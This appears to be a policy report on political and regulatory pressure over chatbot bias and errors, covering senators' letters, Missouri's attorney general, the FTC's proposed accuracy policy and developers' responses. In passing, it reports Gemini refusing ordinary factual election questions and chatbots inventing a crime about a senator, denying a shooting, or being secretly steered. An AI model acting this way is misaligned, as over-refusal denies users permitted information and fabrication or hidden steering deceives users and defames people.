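Google withdrew Gemma from AI Studio almost immediately. On 1 November it said that non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions there, although users had to declare that they were developers to gain access. Google said it had not built the model for that purpose (Nusca, 2025, *U.S. senator says Google AI model hallucinated sexual assault allegations about her*). Two days later Blackburn took credit for the removal on X, according to Engadget.

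Google also sent her a written reply, which is known only from her second letter, dated 19 November. Blackburn (2025) wrote that Google had called hallucinations unavoidable in all language models and had argued that taking Gemma off AI Studio was enough to reduce the risk. She rejected both points. She wrote that users had downloaded Gemma more than 200 million times, that developers were running copies in hundreds of other applications, and that Gemini, Google's main chatbot, did not invent any crime when asked the same question.

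Her objection to the withdrawal was sound, since removing a model from one website does not affect copies people have already downloaded. But she had now expanded her own demand, calling on Google to shut down all its AI models until it could control them, and this had the same flaw. It would have taken away Gemini, which by her account had answered properly, and left the downloaded copies of Gemma running.

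The comparison with Gemini shows that Google could make such errors rarer, but Google may not have been able to make Gemma equally safe. Gemini is a larger system that can search the web, and Google can filter its answers, whereas a developer running a downloaded model can leave such filters out.

Blackburn's weakest claim was that Gemma's errors formed a "consistent pattern of bias against conservative figures". In her first letter, she gave two examples, Starbuck and herself, and did not mention anyone asking Gemma the same question about Democrats. A model that invents crimes for senators of both parties would have produced the same evidence. Engadget's writer made a similar objection, saying that chatbots had also invented many things about his own life.

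### From single answers to election policies in 2026

As the 2026 midterm elections approached, legislators began asking developers about their general policies rather than about individual bad answers. In March, Warner (2026), a Democratic senator from Virginia, urged AI companies to adopt measures against deceptive media, such as a way for victims of impersonation to report it. He was concerned about what people might make with the tools, not about the chatbots' own political answers.

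On 13 May, Representatives Mike Lawler, a Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, Perplexity and X about their chatbots' answers and asked six questions. They cited research from the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, which had found that chatbots often gave wrong or incomplete answers to basic voting questions in 2024. They also worried that chatbots drew on sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia, where campaigns and advocacy groups could spread their own account of an opponent.

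Besides the question about data sources, the letter published by the Office of Rep. Lawler (2026) asked companies:

- how they find and correct biased or inaccurate information about candidates before it reaches users
- whether they had audited their models' answers about federal candidates, and whether they would publish the methods and findings before November
- whether they would label political answers with sources and a measure of confidence
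- how quickly they would correct a factual error reported by a candidate, campaign or elected official
- whether they would promise in writing not to down-rank official campaign and congressional websites

The request for audits was the most useful, because published methods would let outsiders check the results. OpenAI and Anthropic had already released tests of political bias, but these mainly covered issues such as healthcare, not the treatment of individual candidates. A quick way to correct errors would also help someone in Blackburn's position. Campaigns could misuse it by reporting unflattering judgements as errors, although the two representatives asked only about specific factual errors.

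The request about official websites is harder to defend. Lawler and Gottheimer objected that well-funded political groups could shape a chatbot's answers, yet a campaign website is political advertising too. A developer might sensibly trust such a site for a candidate's stated positions and give it less weight on an opponent's record. Protecting congressional websites would also favour sitting members, because challengers don't have them. Every House seat was up for election that November, so House members stood to benefit from the request.

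The letter named no law or penalty. It suggested that AI companies' responsibilities were becoming more like those of a broadcaster or publisher than a software company, and warned that the industry might be "forced to address" the problem later. A company could read this as a hint about future regulation or merely as a prediction.

At least some of the companies answered. On 7 July Lawler and Gottheimer wrote to the Justice Department, the Department of Homeland Security, the Federal Election Commission and the federal cybersecurity agency (Office of Rep. Lawler, 2026). They reported that the companies had acknowledged both their progress and "the limits of voluntary safeguards", and concluded that the government needed to coordinate a response. They urged the agencies to monitor AI threats to the election and to learn more about how the companies tested for political bias. The companies'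 replies do not appear to be public, so it is unclear which of them acknowledged these limits or whether any wanted the agencies involved.

The companies' public statements varied widely. Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, compared them on 10 June, two days before the deadline for replies. OpenAI was taking voting information from the nonprofit Democracy Works and election results from the Associated Press. Anthropic showed users a banner linking to Democracy Works' voting guide. Both discussed political bias, while Google's election statement did not. Meta had published nothing about election safeguards for Meta AI, Perplexity's election page was inactive, and xAI had no clear election policy. The letter may have had little influence on these policies, since OpenAI and Anthropic had other reasons to prepare for the midterms.

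Later in July, Lawler and Gottheimer, who had asked companies to correct biased answers, wrote to the Federal Trade Commission about its proposed policy on accuracy and steering in AI. They feared that the policy would discourage developers from preventing discrimination, according to Gottheimer's office. They also worried about how the commission, which has enforcement powers, might define bias.

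Some viral complaints in 2026 do not seem to have led to any official letter. In March, ChatGPT warned users that links to WinRed, a Republican fundraising platform, might be unsafe, but gave no such warning for the Democratic platform ActBlue. The OECD's *ChatGPT Flags Republican Fundraising Links as Unsafe, Raising Bias Concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI blamed a technical glitch. In *Google Gemini declares only GOP senators violate hate speech policy*, Murray (2026) reports that the same month an author asked Gemini which senators had made statements that broke its hate speech policies, and it named several Republicans and no Democrats. The WinRed case would have been a strong basis for a letter because anyone could compare how ChatGPT treated the two sites, whereas the Gemini case depended on judgements about what counts as hate speech.

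### Comparing the letters

The table sets out the main letters by the signatories' parties, the complaint and the result.

| Letter | Signatories | Complaint | Deadline | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State officials to X, August 2024 | 4 Democrats, 1 Republican | False ballot deadlines | None | Grok linked to Vote.gov |
| Comer to Meta, August 2024 | 1 Republican | Denial of the attack on Trump, possible censorship | 2 weeks | None public; Meta had already updated the answers |
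| Suozzi, Gottheimer, Bacon and others to xAI, July 2025 | 19 Democrats, 1 Republican | Antisemitic and violent posts | None | Written explanation and list of fixes |
| Rosen, Lankford and others to xAI, July 2025 | 14 Democrats, 2 Republicans | Antisemitic posts, poor testing | 3 weeks | None public |
| Blackburn to Google, October 2025 | 1 Republican | Invented crime, bias against conservatives | 1 week | Gemma left AI Studio; written reply |
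| Lawler and Gottheimer to seven companies, May 2026 | 1 Republican, 1 Democrat | Election errors and bias in general | 30 days | Unpublished replies |

Complaints about factual errors got the clearest results. The state officials could prove that Grok was wrong, propose a fix and check whether X had adopted it. Blackburn could prove that Gemma's story was false, and Google acted within days. Nobody could check in the same way whether Google had removed "ideological bias" from Gemma, because Blackburn did not say how to measure it.

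Meta denied any bias, Google blamed hallucinations and xAI blamed a bug. These responses are weak evidence of neutrality, because a company has far more reason to admit a technical fault than a political one. But the officials who alleged bias didn't provide the comparisons that could have proved it.

Officials also have a reason to present complaints about opinions as complaints about errors, because a falsehood is easier to condemn than a view. In a 2024 letter about Gemini, published by Senator Lummis's office, Senators Lummis, Lee and Vance objected to answers that "misrepresent objective facts or refuse to acknowledge widely accepted truths". But one of their examples was Gemini's refusal to compare Hitler with Musk, which contained no factual claim to check.

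The complaints about Grok's antisemitism concerned both a factual error, casting doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust, and an opinion, praise for Hitler. Nearly everyone in American politics rejects that opinion, and xAI itself called the posts contrary to its mission. Objections to the praise could rest on that agreement, as complaints in the other cases rested on a checkable fact.

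The letters signed by members of both parties did not accuse a chatbot of favouring either party. Lawler and Gottheimer warned of bias "in either direction" and asked about procedures. A joint letter may have had to take this neutral position, because a Republican and a Democrat would probably disagree about which way the models lean. Comer and Blackburn, writing without Democrats, each linked an error to the suppression or smearing of conservatives.

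The fastest and most drastic response followed the letter from Blackburn alone, not a letter backed by both parties. Google probably responded this way because the falsehood was undeniable and possibly defamatory, and because taking a model for developers off one website did Google little harm.

Party still influenced which errors officials pursued. Comer and Blackburn complained about falsehoods that hurt Republicans, while Democrats supplied most of the signatures on the letters about Musk's chatbot. One exception was Schmidt, a Republican responsible for his state's ballot deadlines, who signed a complaint about an error that mainly threatened the Democratic candidate there.

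## The consumer-protection demand: Missouri and the ranking of presidents

A state attorney general can sue AI developers on the public's behalf, unlike most of the legislators who wrote to them. On 9 July 2025 Andrew Bailey, Missouri's Republican attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots had ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He suggested that the companies were misleading customers about their products. A year later the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a more careful version of the same theory.

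### The test behind the letters

Bailey took his complaint from MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative group that accuses technology companies of censorship. On 23 June 2025 its researchers gave six chatbots the same instruction: "Rank the last five presidents from best to worst, specifically in regards to antisemitism."

| Chatbot | Company | Trump's place | Letter from Missouri |
|---|---|---|---|
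| ChatGPT | OpenAI | Last | Yes |
| Gemini | Google | Last | Yes |
| Meta AI | Meta | Last | Yes |
| Copilot | Microsoft | Declined to rank | Yes |
| Grok | xAI | First | No |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | First | No |

Missouri sent letters only to the four companies whose chatbots had not ranked Trump first. Platformer pointed out that xAI did not get one, although its chatbot, Grok, had just been calling itself "MechaHitler".

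Bailey's office also got Copilot's answer wrong. In the letter to Microsoft, Bailey (2025) cited the MRC test and wrote that three of the six chatbots, including Copilot, had rated Trump "dead last". But in that test Copilot was the chatbot that refused to rank the presidents. The Missouri Attorney General's press release, *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, listed Copilot among the chatbots that had given "deeply misleading answers", but named only ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini as ranking Trump last.

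The chatbots that ranked the presidents gave reasons that varied in quality. ChatGPT and Gemini criticised Trump's response to far-right antisemitism, and Gemini cited his remark about "very fine people on both sides" after the 2017 march in Charlottesville. MRC Free Speech America objected that Trump had also condemned the neo-Nazis there. DeepSeek cited the same episode in his favour. Meta AI counted Trump's threat to Harvard's tax-exempt status against him, although the threat was over alleged antisemitism. It ranked Joe Biden first, though it said its search results contained no direct information on his stance.

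Meta AI's answer was poor whatever one thinks of Trump. But the group described testing one prompt on one day and did not mention repeating it, so even this answer may not have been typical.

### What Missouri asked for

Bailey's office asked Microsoft whether it had ever designed its algorithms to disfavour people for their politics, and whether it had reason to believe the algorithms did so in practice. It also asked for documents about any use of the AI system to suppress or demote an input "in order to produce a deliberately curated response", and about the reasons for the chatbot's unfavourable ranking of Trump, including any decision to treat him differently from other politicians.

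Platformer noted that the first set could cover virtually every document about training a language model, since developers routinely filter and weight the text they train on, if only to remove spam and duplicates. The second set also covered answers about the founding of the United States. Bailey's press release accused Gemini of "barely concealed radical rhetoric" on that subject, but Brown (2025) observed in *Missouri Harasses AI Companies Over Chatbots Dissing Glorious Leader Trump* that the release gave no example.

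The press release called the letters formal demands, but the letter to Microsoft asked for "voluntary compliance" and set no firm deadline. It asked the company to reply at its earliest convenience and to get in touch if it needed more than 30 days.

Twelve days before the chatbot letters, the Missouri Attorney General's *Attorney General Bailey Issues A Demand Letter To Google And Meta* (2025) announced civil investigative demands to two of the same companies over the alleged suppression of posts about firearms. State law requires recipients of such demands to produce documents. The chatbot letters imposed no such requirement, though Bailey wrote that Microsoft's activities fell "squarely within my authority". A company could ignore the letter, but a compulsory demand might follow.

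Some critics doubted that Bailey meant to win a case. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, told Platformer that such demands can turn up emails in which employees disparage conservatives, and that an official can use these to shame the company into changing its policies. Brown thought the aim was to burden the companies and collect embarrassing material. Both were guessing at his motives, but a request for every record of how staff decided to treat Trump would serve the aim they suspected at least as well as it would serve a false-advertising case.

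In the letter, Bailey complained that the Biden administration had browbeaten social media companies into suppressing speech, and he cited Missouri's lawsuit on the subject. Kazaryan and Haek, writing for the Future of Free Speech, a think tank, argued that he was now attempting the same thing.

### What the state would have to prove

Bailey argued that a company defrauds consumers if it markets a chatbot as neutral or accurate but steers it towards a political view. He relied on the Missouri Merchandising Practices Act, which prohibits deception, misrepresentation and the concealment of important facts in connection with the sale or advertising of goods and services. The state would have to identify something the company had told or hidden from customers, show that it was false or misleading, and connect it to a sale or advertisement. The deceptive statement would have to be the company's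 description of its product, and a bad answer from the chatbot could only be evidence that the description was untrue.

#### The companies' promises

In his letter to Microsoft, Bailey wrote that "we're supposed to believe" chatbots find facts and deliver them free from distortion or bias. He did not quote any promise or identify anyone at Microsoft who had made that claim.

Montana had made a better case in an earlier letter. On 28 February 2024, six days after Google stopped Gemini from drawing people, the Montana Department of Justice (2024) wrote to the company about the chatbot's pictures and text. Attorney General Austin Knudsen quoted Google's published AI principles, in which the company undertook to "strive to make high-quality and accurate information readily available using AI". He argued that Google had misled consumers if it had secretly put its politics ahead of that aim.

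Knudsen also had evidence of a design choice, whereas Bailey inferred one from the chatbots' answers alone. Knudsen cited reports that Google's system secretly added words such as "South Asian" or "non-binary" to users' requests for pictures, and he asked whether this was true and how Google disclosed it. Part of this evidence was weak because it came from Gemini's description of its own workings. But Google had admitted tuning its image feature to show a range of people.

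Developers' warnings to users about errors were a problem for both states. Knudsen's letter quotes Google's notice that Gemini "may display inaccurate info". In 2026, the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) collected similar warnings from the terms of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Gab, and found that none promised perfect accuracy or complete neutrality. It concluded that a reasonable consumer would have little basis for expecting either.

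Knudsen had anticipated this defence. He argued that Google's notices warned that Gemini might make mistakes, but none suggested that Google had designed it to give inaccurate answers for political ends. This is the best argument in either letter, because a warning about mistakes does not tell users about deliberate bias. However, it works only if the state can prove that Google steered the answers deliberately, and a list of answers cannot prove that by itself.

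#### Whether a ranking can be false

Bailey called the prompt a "seemingly simple question" that objective facts could answer. Brown replied that no honest judge would find an objective answer to which president was best on any matter, because the answer depends on a person's values.

The prompt did not specify how to measure a president's record on antisemitism, and the ranking depends on the measure. Trump has a strong claim to first place on policy towards Israel, since he moved the US embassy to Jerusalem and brokered the Abraham Accords between Israel and several Arab states. Ranking presidents by the number of antisemitic incidents would hurt Biden, because the Anti-Defamation League counted 2,026 in 2020 and 9,354 in 2024. Ranking them by their own statements and associations would hurt Trump. The chatbots cited his use of the term "shylock" and his association with the white nationalist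 Nick Fuentes, according to JTA's *Missouri's top lawyer threatens tech companies after AI chatbots rank Trump low*. Each measure has an obvious weakness. For example, a president can support Israel and still tolerate antisemites at home, and no president controls how many incidents happen.

A ranking can still rest on a false statement of fact. If a chatbot had put Trump last because he had supposedly closed the embassy in Jerusalem, the error would be easy to prove. Bailey identified no such error, but complained that the chatbots had given too little weight to facts in Trump's favour.

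The state could instead try to prove that a company had sold a slanted chatbot that it advertised as neutral. One ranking could not prove that, and the state would have to make a separate case against each company, because OpenAI's models are much more slanted than Google's.

#### The connection to a sale

Bailey pointed to the millions of dollars that Microsoft earns from Missourians each year. That revenue shows the company does business in the state, but not that anyone bought a chatbot because of a promise about politics. Many people used the chatbots for free, and many subscribers pay for help with code or office work. The state's case would be strongest for customers who chose a chatbot for political information because its maker advertised neutrality. Such customers may well exist, but the letter to Microsoft included no complaint from one.

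Douek called the idea that leaving Trump off the top of a list could be fraud "performatively ridiculous". That is fair for the ranking alone, but the broader theory is harder to dismiss, because a developer that promised strict neutrality while secretly instructing its chatbot to favour one party would be lying about its product. Bailey had no evidence that any of the four developers had done this.

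### Whether biased answers forfeit Section 230

Bailey made a second threat, suggesting that if Microsoft disregarded objective facts, it might lose the "safe harbor" that federal law gives "neutral publishers".

He meant Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. The law generally does not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provides. This protection does not cover content that the service itself creates, even in part.

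A service does not have to be neutral to receive the protection. Congress wanted services to be able to remove offensive posts without becoming liable for everything they left up, so it expected them to choose between kinds of content. A social network that openly favoured one party would still be protected from most lawsuits over its users' posts.

The threat is also poorly suited to chatbots. Brown notes that it is unclear how Section 230 applies to them, the same difficulty that arose under India's rules. A chatbot might have some claim to protection for text it quotes from a web page. But if the law treats a ranking of presidents as the developer's own content, the developer had no protection to lose, whether or not the ranking was biased. If the law treats the ranking as somebody else's content, bias would not remove the protection.

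Losing Section 230 protection would not make an answer illegal either. As Brown explains, a company is liable for content it creates only if that content breaks another law, and an unflattering opinion about a president generally doesn't. Bailey also didn't need to threaten that protection to pursue his own theory, because Section 230 covers information from other people and would not shield Microsoft from a lawsuit over false statements in its own advertising.

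He described the law somewhat more accurately in his press release than in the letter. He correctly distinguished services that host other people's content from those that create their own, but added a condition not found in the statute about falsely advertising that content as "neutral fact".

Bailey's threat was much weaker than the one India's ministry made over Gemini, because Section 230 has no due-diligence condition for a state attorney general to reinterpret.

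### The demand after Bailey

Bailey left office in September 2025 for a senior post at the FBI, and Catherine Hanaway succeeded him. The attorney general's website now lists the announcement under "OLD Bailey Press Releases". Digital Policy Alert's *Missouri Attorney General requested information from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, and Meta*, an entry in a database of technology regulation, still marked the matter as "under deliberation" in June 2026 and listed no step after the original letters. The entry does not rule out private correspondence, and Hanaway had the same legal powers as Bailey.

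The Trump administration used formal powers for a similar purpose. Two weeks after Bailey's letters, the president signed the order on "woke AI", which bars federal agencies from buying ideologically biased models. A procurement rule proposed in June 2026 would add standards of truthfulness and neutrality to contracts. Suppliers could not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's output, and the model would have to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information was incomplete or contradictory. Bailey had no contract to offer the companies, and he did not give them a standard to meet.

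### The FTC's version of the theory

A second executive order, signed in December 2025, took the deception theory to the federal level. It directed the FTC to explain when federal consumer law overrides state laws that require changes to an AI model's "truthful outputs". The FTC responded on 1 July 2026 with its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a proposal on how it would apply the federal ban on deceptive business practices to companies that market AI. Both of its members voted to seek comments. According to Inside Privacy (2026), the FTC's earlier AI work had mostly concerned false claims about what a product could do.

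The FTC reasons that AI companies tell customers, openly or by implication, that their systems aim for the "best output possible given technological and resource constraints". A user who asks a factual question therefore expects an honest attempt at an accurate answer. A developer that has secretly trained its system to pursue some other aim has probably misled that user. The commission's example is a developer that distorts facts to correct what it considers "historical injustices".

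Inside Privacy notes that the FTC distinguishes hallucinations from steering, and the advocacy group Free Press (2026) quotes the agency's distinction between suppression by design and technological error. This distinction follows from the promise companies supposedly make, because a company that promises the best answer its technology allows does not break that promise when the technology fails.

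The distinction would have mattered in the earlier cases. Google could have defended Gemma's invented accusation against Senator Blackburn as an honest error. But it had deliberately tuned Gemini's pictures, even though it did not intend the result, so the FTC would have had to decide whether the tuning's hidden aim or Google's failure to limit it had misled anyone.

A developer can also avoid liability by telling users clearly and conspicuously that its system puts certain objectives ahead of what they ask for or would otherwise expect. A sentence buried in the terms of service would not be enough. A chatbot sold openly as conservative or progressive could presumably favour that side, but one sold as a general assistant could not do so secretly.

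The FTC's list of motives for hidden steering includes public pressure over inflammatory answers, compliance with a state law, and advancing the politics of the developer or its employees. The commission considers the motive irrelevant, so pressure would be no excuse. If one of the four companies had responded to Bailey by quietly instructing its chatbot never to rank Trump last, it might have been deceiving its users under this theory. The instruction would also have been far stronger evidence of steering than the ranking Bailey complained about. The theory would not penalise the official who applied the pressure.

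The FTC's proposal sets a better test than Missouri's letters. The commission could look for an instruction, a training choice or an internal message that contradicted what the company had told customers, without necessarily having to decide who was the best president on antisemitism. But it would still have to decide which aims count as ideological. In a footnote, the FTC admits that the exact line for bias "may be difficult to draw", and the only case it places clearly over that line is an extreme one, in which a system is forced to put one ideological objective above everything else.

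### Objections to the proposal

Groups with very different politics sent comments, including the libertarian Cato Institute and the ACLU (2026), a civil-liberties organisation. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026) wrote *Comments of TechFreedom* for a technology policy think tank. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) filed a joint comment. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal, arguing that it exceeded the commission's powers and served a political agenda.

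Several critics argued that the First Amendment protects a developer's choices about how its chatbot should answer. That argument depends on whether chatbot output counts as speech, but their objections based on consumer law do not.

#### Vague promises

The FTC relied on marketing statements such as OpenAI's "we're working hard to make AI systems more useful and reliable" and xAI's description of Grok as "truth-seeking". Szóka and colleagues call these puffery, the legal term for boasts too vague to prove true or false. They cite a 2020 ruling that YouTube's lofty statements about free speech could not support a false-advertising claim by PragerU, a conservative video producer.

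Cato compares these slogans with the precedents the FTC cited, in which companies charged customers without consent, hid fees they had promised not to charge, or claimed without scientific support that a product prevented disease. A regulator can check each of these against a bill or a study, but it has no comparable way to check whether Grok seeks the truth.

This objection is strong when a company has offered only a slogan, but weaker when it has made a specific commitment. If a company advertised that its chatbot gives no weight to party but instructed it to consider party, the FTC could compare the advertisement with the instructions.

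#### Missing evidence of what consumers expect

The FTC need not rely on an express promise, because an implied one can also deceive. But Sayyed (2026) points out that the commission's 1983 policy on deception requires it to find an implied promise rather than assume one. If the promise is not evident from the company's words, the FTC needs outside evidence, such as a survey, that reasonable consumers understood the words to imply it.

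The proposal contains little evidence of this kind. The FTC wrote that consumers accept AI answers without further checking more than 90% of the time. Szóka and colleagues traced the figure to a Forbes article about an Anthropic report, in which 8.7% of users checked facts and claims in their conversations with Claude. They object that the rest may have been busy, lazy or not very interested. People can also check an answer outside the conversation, where Anthropic would not see it. Trusting an answer's accuracy is also different from believing that the developer has no political aims.

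The FTC's main example among state laws was Colorado's AI law, which it accused of making companies alter outputs for ideological ends. The ACLU replies that the law targets discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, and that consumers may reasonably expect AI tools to obey anti-discrimination laws. It adds that ignoring discrimination can make a system less accurate. For example, LinkedIn's job-matching algorithm favoured men over women because men applied for jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified.

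#### The FTC as judge of political truth

The best precedent Szóka and colleagues cite is from 2004, when the campaign group MoveOn asked the FTC to investigate Fox News's slogan, "Fair and Balanced". Timothy Muris, the commission's Republican chairman, declined because he saw no way to assess the petition without evaluating the news itself. Encyclopedias had carried even bolder claims, such as the 1922 *Encyclopedia Americana*'s promise of accuracy and fairness without political or religious bias of any kind.

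The FTC has acted over claims about publications, but on narrower grounds. Szóka and colleagues describe its case against Agora Financial, which sold a guide to treating diabetes. A court found only two actionable misrepresentations in the advertising: that the method had nothing to do with changing diet, although part of the guide was about diet, and that science had proved it could reverse diabetes in 28 days. Neither finding required the judge to settle a medical dispute, let alone a political one.

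Cato agrees with the FTC that Colorado's law threatens free expression, but it fears that companies would follow the views of whichever administration was in power. A future commission could declare the opposite answers deceptive. Cato also asks how the FTC would tell a mistake from manipulation. A developer accused of steering would have an incentive to call the answer a hallucination, and an investigator might need to search the developer's training records to disprove that. The exemption for honest error would then lead to document demands much like Missouri's.

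Another of Cato's examples is less persuasive. After the government blocked Anthropic's Fable 5 model over security concerns, the company re-released it with stricter filters that send some questions to less capable models. Cato argues this could count as steering users away from what they asked for, but under the FTC's terms, a prominent notice about the filters should be enough.

#### Disclosure

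The critics also object to the notice. The ACLU points out that the FTC wants disclosures "adequate to shift consumer expectations", an open-ended standard that lets the commission decide afterwards whether a company said enough. Szóka and colleagues argue that a developer would have to label its own product as biased or second-best, even if it sincerely believes its choices improve the answers. For example, a company that adds context about discrimination to an answer may consider the longer answer more accurate.

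Disclosure would be easier to defend if it described what the developer did, such as instructing a chatbot not to rank living politicians, because the company knows that as a fact. To disclose that the chatbot has a political agenda, the company would have to accept the regulator's opinion.

### The case for the proposal

Supporters point to how much people rely on chatbots. *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), notes that consumers use AI for financial and legal guidance, education and medical decisions, and argues that this makes the systems' integrity a matter of consumer protection. In the FTC's announcement (2026), its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, spoke of the "subversion of AI systems for ideological ends".

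The critics accept part of the principle. Szóka and colleagues agree that a chatbot may deceive users if it recommends a product because of a hidden payment, just as a search engine may if it disguises advertisements as ordinary results. ICLE agrees that the FTC can pursue false factual claims in AI marketing. The dispute is over whether a hidden political aim resembles a hidden payment. In both cases, the user cannot see why the chatbot gave the answer it did. But a regulator can identify a payment without judging the answer, while recognising a political aim may require it to hold a political view of its own.

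Szóka and colleagues and ICLE prefer to rely on competition, since users can ask several chatbots the same question and switch if they dislike the answers. This works when people can notice a chatbot's political lean, and outside tests already publicise some leans. It works less well for steering on a single obscure topic, where users have no reason to compare answers. A narrow rule against contradicting specific, published commitments would help with that problem and avoid much of the critics' objection, but the FTC proposed something broader.

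At the end of August 2026, the Federal Register still listed the statement as proposed, with no effective date. A final version would set out how the commission reads existing law, and ICLE doubts that courts would give it much deference. The law firm Steptoe (2026) was already advising companies to check whether their public claims about accuracy match what their models are designed to do, and to document decisions about steering. Those documents would be among the first things an attorney general in Bailey's position would ask for.

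## What developers changed in response

Missouri's letters about the ranking of presidents led to no visible change in any chatbot. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft declined to comment or did not reply when Platformer asked about them. But Google removed Gemma from one of its websites within hours of Senator Blackburn's letter. Outsiders can often see that a company reacted to a viral answer, but it is much harder to show that an official's complaint caused the reaction.

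### Kinds of response

| Response | Speed | What else it affects | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apology or explanation | Hours to days | Nothing in the chatbot | The statement, but rarely whether it is accurate |
| Blocking a topic | Hours to days | Harmless questions on the same topic | Refusals, if somebody tests for them |
| Pausing a feature | Hours | Every use of the feature | The pause itself |
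| Withdrawing a model | Hours | Everyone using it on that site, but not downloaded copies | The withdrawal |
| Changing the system prompt | Hours | Potentially any answer | Little, unless the company publishes the prompt |
| Retraining | Weeks to months | Potentially any answer | Sometimes a new version name, seldom the reason |
| Publishing a neutrality policy | Weeks to months | Nothing, until the company applies it to the model | The text, and any test results |
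| Silence | Immediate | Nothing | Nothing, even if the company has changed the chatbot |

An apology or explanation is the easiest response for a company. A day after the Indian minister's charge, Google said it had addressed the problem with Gemini's answer about Modi, but it did not say what it had changed. Google announced no specific fix after the March 2026 complaint about Gemini's all-Republican list of senators. It responded that surveys showed the chatbot to be among the least biased models, according to Fox News' *Google Gemini declares only GOP senators violate hate speech policy, zero Democrats*.

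Blocks are easier to trace than other changes. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, sort refusals by their form. An error message, or an identical sentence in reply to many different questions, suggests a filter outside the model. A refusal that the model words differently each time more likely comes from fine-tuning. Outsiders can therefore reasonably guess which layer produced a refusal, but not why the developer wanted it.

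Prompt changes and retraining are harder to spot because the chatbot goes on answering. Both can also alter answers that nobody complained about.

Outsiders can test whether a chatbot follows a published policy, but a consumer-protection agency can also enforce specific promises in it. OpenAI's policy, as Prem and Kshirsagar quote it, is that ChatGPT should not conceal relevant facts or viewpoints to nudge users in a particular direction. Anthropic wants Claude to make the strongest case for most viewpoints when asked and to avoid politically loaded terms. Prem and Kshirsagar suggest that companies may now be more willing to answer election questions because they think they have found a workable form of neutrality.

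When a developer says nothing publicly, it is hard to tell whether it changed its chatbot. Platformer argues that most technology companies think it wiser to appease Republican officials quietly than to oppose them openly. Its examples come from social media, such as Meta's decision to stop fact-checking political posts after politicians complained. These examples make quiet changes to chatbots plausible, but they don't show that any of the four companies changed its chatbot in response to pressure from Missouri.

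### How Google limited Gemini's answers on elections

Google's limits on election answers are the best-documented block, and Google planned them before the dispute over Modi. *How we’re approaching the 2024 U.S. elections* (December 2023) announced that, "out of an abundance of caution", Google would restrict the kinds of election questions that Bard (later renamed Gemini) and the AI feature in Google Search would answer, starting in early 2024.

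Restrictions on political answers seem to have covered American politics first. In screenshots that angered an Indian minister in February 2024, Gemini referred a question about Trump to Google Search but answered one about Modi.

On 12 March, Google announced in *Supporting the 2024 Indian General Election* (2024) that it had begun extending its restrictions on election questions to India. This was 18 days after the minister accused Gemini of breaking the law and 11 days after his ministry's first advisory. TechCrunch mentioned the advisory when it reported the change, but a Google spokesperson said the company was carrying out what it had announced in December, according to CNBC's *Google restricts election-related queries for its Gemini chatbot* (2024).

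Google's explanation is credible but incomplete. TRT World's *Google restricts AI chatbot Gemini from commenting on global elections* (2024) describes the December announcement as covering the United States, which would make India an addition. The announcement itself was less clear, because its title referred to American elections but its text began with the many important elections due around the world in 2024. India was about to announce the dates of its own elections, so Google had a reason to act there even without a complaint. The minister may have led Google to impose the block sooner or make it broader, but the public evidence is not enough to establish either.

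The block also applied outside India, and to factual questions as well as opinions. In March 2024, Tech Monitor asked Gemini whether Biden should win a second term and how to register to vote in the UK, and got the same refusal to both. TechCrunch found that questions with typos sometimes got through, which suggests that the filter matched particular words. In June, WIRED found that Gemini would not say who had won the 2020 presidential election, according to TheWrap's *Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will* (2026).

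In July 2024 Gemini also refused to discuss the attempt to kill Donald Trump. "Gemini is responding as intended," a Google spokesperson said in Fox Business' *Google AI chatbot refuses to answer questions about Trump assassination attempt* (2024). The block kept Gemini from making false denials of the shooting like Meta AI's, but users still suspected Google of trying to influence the election, mainly because of its search suggestions.

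Google extended the policy that August to AI summaries in Search, summaries of YouTube live chats, Gemini's image generation and Gems (customised versions of Gemini). *The silence of the LLMs* (Urman and Makhortykh, 2025) concluded that Gemini withheld more political information than Google had confirmed. 404 Media reported in *Google’s Gemini AI Doesn’t Want to Talk About Palestine* that Gemini would say where Israel is but not where Palestine is, though it could not establish why.

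Google kept the restrictions after the 2024 elections. HTML.it's *Google continua a limitare le risposte di Gemini sulla politica* reports tests from March 2025 in which Claude, Meta AI and ChatGPT consistently answered political questions that Gemini often refused. Gemini once called Trump a "former president" and then declined a follow-up question. Google attributed the error to Trump's two separate terms. The restrictions had protected Google from complaints about Gemini's political answers, but by then several of Trump's advisers on AI, including Elon Musk, were accusing Google and OpenAI of censorship for limiting what their chatbots would discuss.

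By 2026 Google had largely reversed the policy, and Prem and Kshirsagar report that it now lets Gemini respond to election questions. On 9 September, Richardson (2026) announced in *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* that Google was adding polling places, registration deadlines and live results to the Gemini app and to the AI features in Search. Democracy Works, the nonprofit that supplies some of the data, was slightly more cautious, saying in *Continuing Our Partnership with Google for the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) that the information would reach the Gemini app "soon". In *We’re committed to supporting democratic processes around the world*, Google promises neutral tools that offer a range of perspectives when users ask for an opinion.

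Some refusals continued after the reversal. On 28 October 2026, six days before the midterms, TheWrap found that AI Mode, the chatbot in Google Search, would not name the winner of the 2020 election, although Gemini named Joe Biden. Trump had boasted at a rally eleven days earlier about his hold over Google, which made the timing look suspicious.

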